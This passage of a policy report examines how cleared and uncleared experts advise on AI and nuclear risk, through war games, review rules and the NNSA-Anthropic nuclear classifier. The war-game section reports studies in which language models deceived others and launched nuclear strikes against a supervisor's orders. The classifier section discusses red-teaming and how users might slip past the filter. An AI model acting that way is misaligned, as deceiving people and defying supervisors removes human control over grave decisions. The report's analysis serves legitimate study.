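A civilian can also take a temporary government post. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, possibly extended to four, and the two employers can share the cost. Other routes are open to people from companies. Even the faster routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a clearance can take longer. The government's newest scheme, the US Tech Force, mainly recruits people early in their careers, according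 to the institute's *US Tech Force*. It is less suited to a senior researcher who can spare only a few weeks.

| Institution | How a civilian joins | Who can end the arrangement | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs | Takes a job or consults | The sponsoring agency | Operating |
| JASON | Members elect new members | The agency that pays for its support | Active this year; main contract past its end date |
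| Pentagon boards | The defence secretary approves appointments | The defence secretary | Several rebuilt with new members |
| National Academies committees | The Academies appoint members for one study | The agency that pays for the study | Operating with less federal money |
| Temporary posts | An agency hires or borrows the person | The agency, or the end of the term | Operating; Tech Force is new |

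### The planned reserve of AI experts

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. One sentence gives the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of non-governmental AI specialists, who would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". Press accounts and official summaries drew attention to the reserve, but the memorandum contains very few commitments about it. It does not set the reserve's size, pay, legal status or rules on publication, or specify whether members would receive clearances in advance.

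The 120 days ended on 3 October. No agency appears to have announced a member, a budget or a way to apply. Officials may still have met the deadline, because they only had to begin efforts and could have done so in private. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, issued the same day as the memorandum, goes further and refers to "establishing" the reserve.

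The reserve's usefulness will probably depend on whether its members are cleared in advance. The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a pool of experts whom the government would clear before a crisis. If officials instead started vetting when a crisis began, most members would still be waiting for clearance when it ended. Citizenship would remain a problem either way. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees a wider gap between what the memorandum says and people's confidence that the administration will carry it out (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

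Another part of the memorandum, which may matter sooner, gives defence, energy and intelligence officials the same 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, working together to try to break AI systems, and help with vetting staff. This could benefit company employees but would not benefit independent academics.

### The 2008 review of the bioterrorism risk assessment

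In 2006, DHS finished a large computer-based assessment of bioterrorism risk under a 2004 presidential directive. It compared 28 biological agents to help officials decide which defences to pay for. DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. Gregory Parnell, a decision analyst at the US Military Academy, chaired the review committee, which included specialists in statistics, risk analysis and public health.

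The bioterrorism risk assessment was classified, but the committee had access to it and could question the people behind it. The National Research Council, then the Academies' working arm, published the committee's findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee found that the documentation was incomplete and very hard to understand, and that data for important parameters were missing. Neither its members nor independent scientists with clearances could have reproduced the results.

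The committee objected mainly to how the model treated terrorists. DHS had used an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. An analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path and combines the result with the estimated harm. Engineers use event trees for accidents in nuclear power stations, where a valve fails at a certain rate, but a terrorist can watch what the defenders do and change plans.

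A risk estimate can greatly overstate the benefit of a defence if it assumes that terrorists will not adapt. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and one with agent B would kill 900, and experts give A an 80 per cent chance of being the terrorist's choice. The expected toll of an attack is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 900, or 980 deaths. A new vaccine then cuts the toll from A to 100. A terrorist who knows about the vaccine will choose B and kill 900 people, so the true reduction is about 8 per cent. An estimate that kept the original probabilities would put the expected toll at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900, or 260 deaths, a reduction of almost three-quarters.

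The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. Decision trees can do this, as can models in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

The committee also objected that DHS had normalised the results, reporting the risk from each agent relative to the others. If a new defence halved the risk from every agent, the normalised results would stay the same, and an official could not tell whether the spending had achieved anything. The committee thought the model was more complex than the evidence justified. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these faults under the oversight of a senior independent panel.

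The committee was able to publish all this in an open report because its criticisms concerned the structure of the model, which it could explain without disclosing the secret inputs or the ranking of the agents. Appendices used illustrative figures to show how the alternative methods would work.

Publication let other specialists challenge the review. Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010), who included a DHS official, defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that experts can estimate the probabilities of attackers' choices and that no single method is enough. They had a point, because a model that assumes a perfectly informed attacker can also mislead. But the committee's objection still applies wherever analysts use fixed probabilities to judge a defence that the attacker can see. DHS produced further editions of the assessment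 after the review.

Most of the committee's case did not depend on classified information. A statistician with a fair description of the method could have objected to its fixed probabilities, but would not have known how DHS was using them without access. Access also made it harder for officials to dismiss the critics as uninformed. For AI risk, this suggests that agencies should be asked to release their methods even when they must withhold their data. An estimate of how much a model helps terrorists could contain the same mistake if it assumes that terrorists will keep using the model after its safeguards improve.

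### Review delays and self-censorship

Prepublication review can keep a cleared researcher out of a public debate while it still matters. In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former officials challenged the review systems of four agencies. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited 11 months for a decision on one of his books. Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator, waited nearly eight months to publish a book about the interrogation of prisoners. Richard Immerman, whose case is closer to an academic adviser's, was a historian who had taken a temporary intelligence post. He said reviewers later demanded cuts to material he had drawn from published sources.

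The five argued that vague standards and long delays led them to censor themselves. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The appeals court relied on *Snepp v. United States* (1980), which let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. Courts are therefore unlikely to help cleared researchers who face a slow or excessive review, though researchers can still challenge particular cuts.

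Defenders of review reply that it covers only subjects connected with the person's secret work, and that it gives cleared authors an official answer, while an uncleared writer on nuclear weapons can never be sure that officials will not object. This is a fair reply for a historian who can wait to publish, but it is weaker for an AI researcher, whose results may be out of date within months. A research group can reduce the damage by having one or two members get clearances while the others stay uncleared and write the public papers. The cleared members then have to be careful not to steer their colleagues with hints.

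### Dependence on the sponsor

An adviser who displeases a sponsor can lose access as well as income. The JASON advisory panel has nearly closed more than once. In 2002 it refused to let the Pentagon agency that oversaw it choose new members, and it survived through a change in its administration (Physics World). In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its support for JASON, which became public when Representative Jim Cooper asked about it at a hearing (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). NNSA then paid for three studies under an eight-month, $5 million contract (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019).

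Congress later directed the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The Pentagon requested no money for this, and the House added $3 million, according to FAS's *JASON Abides*. JASON survived because it had more than one customer and some supporters in Congress, protections that an advisory board belonging to one official lacks. The 2025 dismissals had a precedent under the other party. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin removed the members of 31 Pentagon panels in 2021, many of whom his predecessor had appointed in the previous administration's last weeks.

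The sponsor can also control who reads the advice. Congress ordered JASON's study *Plutonium Aging* (2026), yet its unclassified summary was marked for distribution only to NNSA and its contractors. The public can read the summary because Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, has posted a copy with freedom-of-information redactions.

The terms of these arrangements matter even though, as their defenders say, any adviser needs money from somewhere and the agency controls the secrets anyway. The 2008 committee could publish severe criticism because the Academies had chosen its members and the law favoured publication. A researcher who is offered access should try to get a written guarantee that they can publish an unclassified summary before the work starts, while it is still easy to turn the work down.

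### Ellsberg's warning

Daniel Ellsberg held high clearances as an analyst at RAND and in the Pentagon before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he describes advice he gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. Kissinger would soon receive clearances he had not known existed. Ellsberg told him that he would first be exhilarated, then feel foolish for having written about the same subjects without the secret information, and before long think that everyone without it was a fool.

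Ellsberg expected the last stage to do the most harm. A person with secret knowledge listens to an outsider and wonders what the outsider would say if he knew the same things. He is also busy concealing what he knows, so he stops learning from people who may understand the subject better than he does. He may take years to notice that the secret reports are often wrong too.

This is one man's observation, and Ellsberg was a partial exception to it. It also gives no reason to think that secret information is useless, which comparing forecasters with and without it can test more directly. But it describes a likely problem for AI work, where the people who best understand a model are often foreign, young or employed by a company, and have no clearance. A weapons scientist may discount these experts' account of how the model behaves because the experts do not know which of its answers are correct.

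JASON's members have some protection against discounting outsiders' views, because they spend most of the year among uncleared colleagues who are free to disagree with them. Other cleared groups could invite uncleared specialists to criticise the unclassified parts of a draft. They could also record their estimates before reading the classified material and again afterwards. If the estimates barely changed, they would have less reason to discount what outsiders told them.

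## Unclassified meetings and war games with military participants

Much of the useful contact between officers and civilian researchers requires no security clearance. An officer can draw on published doctrine and general experience to explain how a headquarters reaches a decision or point out where a scenario is unrealistic. A civilian can explain how an AI model fails without knowing where the armed forces plan to use it. Such meetings depend on whether the officer is allowed to attend and what the officer is allowed to say.

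### What an officer may say

An officer who attends an outside meeting on duty represents the armed forces. American officers usually need official clearance for prepared remarks on defence policy. If they speak in a personal capacity and mention their rank, they must say that the views are their own. The secrecy rules apply whether they speak on duty or in a personal capacity, and still cover classified documents that have leaked. British officers also need permission before speaking in public about defence.

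An officer can usually describe published procedures, react to a fictional crisis and explain what kinds of problems slow a staff down. The officer normally cannot discuss real plans, the performance of particular weapons or the current readiness of units.

The pattern of an officer's answers can also reveal a secret. If a researcher suggests four figures for the time a procedure takes, and the officer rejects three and declines to comment on the fourth, everyone present has learned the answer. The officer therefore has to decline to discuss the subject at all from the start, and civilians should not treat the refusal as a hint.

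### Standing channels

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, runs an academic alliance with universities and military colleges that teach deterrence. Members meet the command's staff at conferences and hear what problems the command wants studied. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, runs a programme called Strategic Multilayer Assessment, which puts military commanders' questions to academics and other outside specialists and publishes many of the answers. In both arrangements, civilians mainly inform the military, and they may never learn whether anyone used their work.

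Semi-official dialogues connect specialists from different countries. In a "track 2" dialogue, all participants are private citizens, often including retired officers and former officials. In a "track 1.5" dialogue, serving officials also attend, usually in a personal capacity. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019 and have worked on a shared glossary. Participants can test an idea without committing a government to it, but neither government has to act on what the participants agree on.

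Many of these meetings use the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule protects officers from embarrassment, but it does not permit anyone to discuss classified information.

### The 2025 suspension and the rule that followed

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2025) reports that Pentagon staff received an email on 24 July 2025 suspending participation in all think-tank and research events until further notice. The previous week, the department had pulled its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a prominent annual conference, just before it opened. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon pulls speakers from Aspen Security Forum day before event* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying the forum's values did not align with the department's.

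*Pentagon Halts Participation in Think Tank Events* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the order covered officers, civil servants and senior enlisted leaders, and that officials wanted to see remarks in advance for any event they approved. Some lower-ranking personnel did not know whether they could still join war games hosted by think tanks, according to AlterNet's *'Unquestioning' worship*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a more detailed approval system in a memo of 15 September 2025. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), he kept the power to refuse any host that had not shown "professionalism", but wrote that the department would also meet institutions that disagreed with it. The wording leaves officials wide discretion.

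The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025) shows how one service applies the memo. Marines need written approval to take part in an outside event in their official capacity, even for "mere attendance". Colonels and anyone more junior need approval from the first general, admiral or senior civilian executive above them. Lieutenant generals and generals need approval from the director of the Marine Corps staff. The request must include the host, the type of event, the other participants if known, and the benefits of attending. It must also state whether journalists will attend and whether the Chatham House Rule applies.

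Events that the department hosts are exempt from this approval system, as are meetings between militaries and some contract meetings. Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which relays a Politico report, also lists certain briefings for people with security clearances as exempt. The exemption for department-hosted events probably covers Strategic Command's conferences for its academic partners. A university that wants officers in its war game may therefore do better to ask a military college to host it.

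One of the memo's principles is that an event should reach a broad audience. This principle suits a televised panel better than a closed workshop of 20 people, but an officer is more likely to admit in the workshop that a procedure works badly.

Pentagon staff still needed permission to attend outside events in November 2026. WFTV's *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026) reports that officials also remained barred from the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, which draws about 300 people a year. That month Hegseth signed a classified memo limiting attendance at conferences and think-tank events with Canadian personnel, according to people familiar with it cited in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* (Slayton, 2026). A Pentagon spokesman said the memo would not affect intelligence cooperation, the two countries'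 joint air defence command or work through NATO.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many requests it approves or refuses, so the effect on research is hard to measure. The paperwork alone probably discourages some officers, especially when a refusal might attract their superiors' attention.

### A worked case: the February 2026 roundtable

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, held a roundtable in Washington on AI and nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, was the partner and funder. More than 60 people attended from government, think tanks, universities, companies and philanthropy, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Bacon, a retired Air Force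 brigadier general, also gave their views.

The organisers did not publish how many serving officers attended, if any did. The roundtable was part of a series of six roundtables and six briefings that had more than 300 attendees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists the 64 who agreed to be publicly acknowledged. None is listed with a military post, and one American diplomat is listed in a personal capacity. Officers may have attended and preferred not to be named.

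The organisers sent participants two short papers in advance. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote about which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote about AI in nuclear weapons work. Long knew the subject from his time as deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, but could write about it using public facts.

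Long begins his paper with the Black Book, the binder of reference material that helps a president make a nuclear decision quickly. He asks whether the same information on a tablet would change the decision. He then adds links to databases, then software that tries to predict what the president wants to know, and finally software that recommends a course of action. Participants in an unclassified discussion can argue about which step goes too far without knowing what is in the binder.

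He and the participants looked at nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The participants identified eight possible uses of AI in the wider nuclear enterprise, from weapons research and maintenance to advising leaders and directing forces. They thought using AI for research might be less risky, while using it to support decisions could carry extreme risk. Long was more open to decision aids if officials treated each further step with considerable caution.

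Opinions also differed on using AI in early warning. Participants thought that using it to combine sensor data might make errors more likely. In Long's view, the added risk of a false alarm is modest because the existing American system is already partly automated. A public meeting could not settle this, since the answer depends on how often the present system gives false alarms and how officers catch them.

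One panellist argued that delay can be useful in a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The organisers contrasted this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because armed forces can adopt AI quickly for maintenance without shortening the time for a nuclear decision.

Participants often compared AI with nuclear weapons but doubted that governments could copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and still control them. Panda added that inspectors can define a significant quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium far more easily than a dangerous amount of computing power.

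The organisers drew up five policy options, which no participant had to endorse. They proposed firm limits on AI in launch decisions, special tests for AI in nuclear systems, and starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance. They also proposed regular exchanges between AI developers, weapons laboratories and military operators, and small international agreements that could grow over time.

The organisers recorded no votes or numerical estimates, so readers cannot tell how many participants held a particular view. However, participants repeatedly observed that policymakers and AI developers know too little about each other's fields. Discussions can reveal such gaps, but they do not require participants to act on what they say, as war games do.

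### How a war game works

A war game is a model of a conflict in which people make the decisions. The players' decisions change what happens next, which in turn limits what they can do.

Suppose the designers of a war game want to know whether an AI warning tool would lead governments to put nuclear forces on alert sooner. They write a scenario in which two invented countries dispute an island, and one country's tool gives a 70 per cent chance that the other is preparing to launch missiles. Using invented countries lets officers play without showing what their own government would do, but it also removes the history and alliances that shape real decisions. Some designers therefore prefer real countries and accept that officers will be more guarded.

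Next the designers decide how often the tool is wrong, how long a missile takes to arrive and how long a human check takes. If the real figure is secret, they can use a public estimate or try several generic ones, such as one false alarm in 10 warnings and one in 100. If players behave the same way with each figure, the secret one may matter little for this question. If their behaviour changes, it is worth asking a cleared specialist to examine why the figure matters.

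The players then form teams, each with roles such as president, defence minister and military chief. Each team receives only the information its government would have. It discusses the situation, chooses an action within a time limit and records its reasons.

After each round, someone has to decide what the players' actions caused, a step designers call adjudication. An expert umpire can handle unexpected moves, but personal beliefs can influence the rulings. Written rules, combat tables and dice are easier for outsiders to check, but they cover only the moves that the designers foresaw. Many games use both an umpire and written rules.

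The designers then repeat the game with new players, because the first group knows what is coming. They should change one thing at a time, because if they add a faster missile and a less accurate tool in the same run, they cannot tell which one changed the result. After the game, they ask the players why they acted as they did. The answers may be more useful than the outcome, because the score sheet does not show whether a team waited out of caution or because it misread the rules.

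### The Taiwan invasion game

The best-known recent unclassified game comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes the game, which modelled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. People from military, government and think-tank backgrounds played it 24 times, with each turn representing three and a half days. The designers based the combat rules as far as possible on history and published research instead of an umpire's opinion.

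In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. When Taiwan fought alone, China won.

CSIS kept its Taiwan war game unclassified so that the public could debate its assumptions. The Pentagon plays its own games on Taiwan, but outsiders hear only fragments of the results and cannot see the rules. CSIS published its rules and assumptions along with the outcomes, so critics can point to the exact assumption they dispute. Public documents left it unclear, for example, whether one American air-launched missile could hit ships at sea, so the designers tried both possibilities.

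The drawback of this choice is that some of the public data on weapons is probably wrong. Classified data would have removed some of those errors, but not the uncertainty about how untested weapons and crews would perform in a large war.

CSIS has used similar methods since. It ran 15 games on nuclear escalation over Taiwan, which it published in December 2024, and 26 on a Chinese blockade in 2025. In the nuclear games, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. The designers reached this finding without access to any country's nuclear plans.

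### Comparing experts with language models

War games take hours of busy people's time, so researchers have asked whether language models could replace the players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models of the time, including GPT-4. The human teams and the models faced the same fictional crisis between the United States and China and chose from the same kinds of response.

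The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts but differed on particular actions and on how much force to use. The results also depended on the model and on whether it chose for the whole team at once or first wrote out a discussion between the players. In these discussions, the simulated players agreed far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which is a serious fault in a substitute for real people.

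Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented nations, with no human players. According to the summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, sometimes suddenly.

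Those models are all obsolete, but later results are no more reassuring. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Fujimoto and Benz report that models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Some launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games.

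These later studies cannot show whether newer models behave more or less like experts, because neither included a comparable group of human players. No one seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison on a similar scale with current models. A scenario that rewards nuclear use may also produce a high rate of it, so human players might have used nuclear weapons often in Payne's game too.

For now, models are more useful for testing a game than for playing it in place of people. Designers can run a draft game 100 times overnight to find a rule that makes one side win every time, fix the rule, and then invite officers to play.

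### What practitioners add, and what a game cannot show

Practitioners' clearest contribution is their knowledge of procedure. A civilian designing a war game may assume that a leader sees a warning and gives an order. An officer will ask who checks the warning, who joins the call and what happens if one of them cannot be reached. Each of these intermediate steps may add minutes or a person who can object, and AI might affect them more than the final decision.

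Officers also know that crews get tired, aircraft need maintenance and a unit cannot stay on high alert for weeks. A team without this knowledge may choose an action that no real force could carry out. An officer can often point this out in general terms without revealing how long a particular unit could last.

The claim that practitioners have better judgment has less support. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that researchers tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Few of these experiments resembled a military crisis, so officers might still differ from civilians in one. But organisers should not assume that a choice is realistic merely because an officer made it.

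Officers also have biases. They may favour their own service's weapons or follow published doctrine because it is the safe choice. An officer who knows the real plan would either reveal it by playing it or mislead the researchers by avoiding it. Having that officer play an invented country or criticise other teams' moves reduces this problem.

Organisers could test how much officers add by running the same game with military and civilian teams, but they would need many teams. Suppose seven of ten civilian teams raised the alert level and four of ten military teams did. Even if both groups were equally cautious, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The organisers might learn more from the teams' recorded reasons than from the count.

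A small number of runs also cannot give the probability of a war or of its outcome. An outcome with a 37 per cent chance of occurring in each run will occur three times in a row about one time in 20 (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The designers deliberately changed the conditions between the 24 Taiwan runs, so the runs are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

The main problem is that people choose the rules, and more runs would not solve it. If a combat table gives a missile twice its real accuracy, 1,000 runs will repeat the same error. The scenario also assumes that a crisis has already begun, so the game can't be used to estimate how likely the crisis is. And the players know that nobody will die. Games are more useful for finding decisions that planners had not considered and assumptions that change the result.

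### A protocol for a mixed meeting

Organisers of a one-day meeting with officers and civilian researchers can reduce most of these problems with some preparation.

1. Write one question that participants can answer without secrets, such as "At which steps might an AI summary lead a staff to skip a check?" List the subjects that nobody will discuss, including real plans, current readiness and weapon design.

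2. Ask a military college or command to host. If none will, send each officer's office the agenda, host details, guest list and media rules early enough for approval. The National Guard Bureau's *Request for Participation in External Engagement* (2025) is a useful checklist, because Guard members must state on it exactly what information they would convey. Invite a retired practitioner as well, in case approval does not come.

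3. Send everyone a short paper based on public sources, with invented countries and generic figures. Don't ask officers whether the figures are right. Keep technical details to published material if foreign nationals will attend, because export controls may apply.

4. Agree on what happens if someone goes too far. Anyone may stop the discussion without giving a reason, and nobody guesses at the reason. If an officer thinks that someone has disclosed a secret, participants stop taking notes, do not repeat or email the remark, and let the officer contact a security office.

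5. Have each person write down an estimate and a reason before the discussion starts, and again at the end. This keeps the most senior person from setting everyone's answer and shows whether the meeting changed any minds.

6. Play a short game with mixed teams in the morning. In the afternoon, change one assumption and play again with people in different roles. The second run will not be independent, so use it to find out why decisions changed and not to count outcomes.

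7. Give one person the job of taking notes under the Chatham House Rule. Agree in advance which passages the officers' offices will review and by what date. Limit the review to the officers' own contributions where possible, so that an agency cannot hold up the civilians' conclusions.

8. Publish the scenario, the rules, the range of estimates and the number of serving officers, retired officers and civilians who took part. Record disagreements with the number of people on each side. If a dispute depends on a secret figure, state which figure it is and pass the question to someone with a clearance.

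## How a nuclear weapons agency helped build an AI safeguard without sharing secrets

When a question depends on a secret, civilians can pass it to someone with a clearance, who must then find an answer that uncleared people are allowed to see. NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, did this for Anthropic in 2024 and 2025. It gave the company a list of warning signs but kept what it knew about weapons to itself. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign.

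### From secret tests to a shareable list

NNSA red-teamed Claude, meaning its testers tried to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that Axios reported would last until February 2025. Because the model ran in a top secret environment, the testers could presumably enter classified details that they could not have sent to a company's ordinary servers. Anthropic did not publish the findings.

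Marking Claude's answers as right or wrong would have disclosed weapon data, so NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators". These help separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's team receive it. The list is still not public and may carry a marking such as controlled unclassified information.

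The indicators reveal less than a corrected transcript because they are used to judge whether a conversation is concerning, not whether its physics is right. A scientist who marks a conversation as concerning reveals only that the agency would want someone to look at it, since a conversation full of bad physics can be as concerning as an accurate one. For example, the hypothetical indicator "the user wants to get round controls on nuclear material" would cover someone who asks how to buy such material without export papers, but it confirms nothing about how a weapon works.

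Even these labels can reveal something if there are enough of them. If the agency labelled thousands of prompts that each differed by one technical detail, the pattern of labels would show which details the agency cared about. Indicators therefore have to stay fairly general, which makes them safer to share but less precise.

### Invented conversations as a stand-in

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They then needed to check it with NNSA, but neither partner could show the other its best evidence. The agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes this gap between the two organisations as harder than the technical work. They got around it with synthetic data, in this case invented prompts:

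1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

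The method protected both partners' information and gave Anthropic a set of labels checked by weapons specialists, which it could not have produced alone. However, prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble each other, so 300 of them may test the classifier less thoroughly than 300 unrelated conversations would. The repeated cycle could also have made the final score too high, if Anthropic adjusted the classifier after seeing its mistakes and then scored it on similar prompts. Anthropic has not said whether it kept a fresh set of prompts for the last test.

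### Reading the test results

Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing on synthetic data, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall.

Anthropic did not publish the share of concerning prompts in the test, but the other figures imply it. Call the share *p*. The classifier was right on 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and on all the benign ones, so:

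0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives 0.052*p* = 0.038, so *p* is about 0.73. Because the published figures are rounded, the share of test prompts that were concerning could be anywhere from 71 to 75 per cent. If the figures come from the 300 or so prompts that FedScoop mentions, roughly 220 were concerning and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about a dozen of the concerning ones.

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of concerning and harmless prompts. A program that called every prompt concerning would have scored 73 per cent on this test. On real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a program that called everything benign would be right nearly all the time but would miss every concerning prompt. The 96.2 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in use, and the other two figures are more informative.

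The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2 per cent of errors as harmless conversations that the tool had marked as harmful. Axios later corrected this to harmful conversations that the tool had marked as harmless.

A miss rate of 5.2 per cent may be acceptable if the company looks at a user's conversations together. If the misses were random, someone who made 20 attempts would on average get one past the classifier and set off 19 flags. The misses might not be random, because a person who found a style of question that the classifier did not recognise could keep using it. Anthropic described the test prompts as clear examples, so the detection rate for users who disguise their purpose could be much lower.

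### False flags when real cases are rare

The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 80 benign prompts in the test, but with so few prompts, that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 3.7 per cent. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of all benign conversations, the chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* independent ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

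Even a much lower false-positive rate could overwhelm reviewers if dangerous conversations are rare. Anthropic has not published how common they are, but if one conversation in 100,000 were concerning and the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of those, it would flag about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations in every ten million. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 100,000 false flags, or roughly 1,000 for each true one.

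| False-positive rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | False flags for each true one | Benign test prompts needed, without one error, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 3,900 | 80 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,050 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 11 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 | 300,000 |

The example is probably too pessimistic in applying the same error rate to every conversation, since a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag a request for a soup recipe. Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects and that only those can be falsely flagged. Ten million conversations would include 9,900 harmless nuclear ones, and a 1 per cent error rate would produce 99 false flags, about as many as the true ones.

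The workload thus depends heavily on the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, which the published test results do not include. Anthropic could have staff review a random sample of flagged conversations and use it to estimate the total number of false flags. Dividing that number by the number of harmless conversations screened, which is close to the total screened because almost all conversations are harmless, would give the rate. Anthropic could publish it without revealing the indicators or any user's words.

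### What happened with real users

By August 2025 Anthropic was testing the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some harmless conversations, although Anthropic had taken the results on synthetic data as a sign that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Events in the Middle East, probably the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations.

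A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, caught these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to building a bomb might look suspicious on its own, but it looks like a reaction to the news when reviewed alongside dozens of similar questions from the same week.

A second step can greatly reduce the burden without being very accurate. In the example with 100,000 false flags and 95 true ones, suppose it cleared 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 90 per cent of the true ones. About 1,000 false flags and 85 true ones would remain, or 12 to one, which a team of human reviewers could probably handle. However, the second step would also clear about ten real cases. Someone with bad intentions might also be harder to notice during a surge of news, because their questions would be among many innocent ones.

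Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. Some of its own red teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine tests, and the classifier flagged them. This was a useful blind test, but the red teamers were not trying to evade the classifier. The test also shows that the classifier assesses text, not intent. An outside researcher testing Claude's nuclear safeguards would probably set off the same flags, and company reviewers would have to work out who the person was. Anthropic has published no counts of true or false flags from real traffic.

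### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies had a similar method long before AI. An analyst writes a secret report and adds a version without the sources and methods for readers who aren't cleared to see the full report. The line between the two is called a tear line, because an official could once tear the page there and hand over the lower part. The secret part might describe an intercepted call between two named people that revealed a plan to steal a radioactive source from a hospital. Below the line, the police might read only that thieves may target radioactive sources at hospitals in their region this month.

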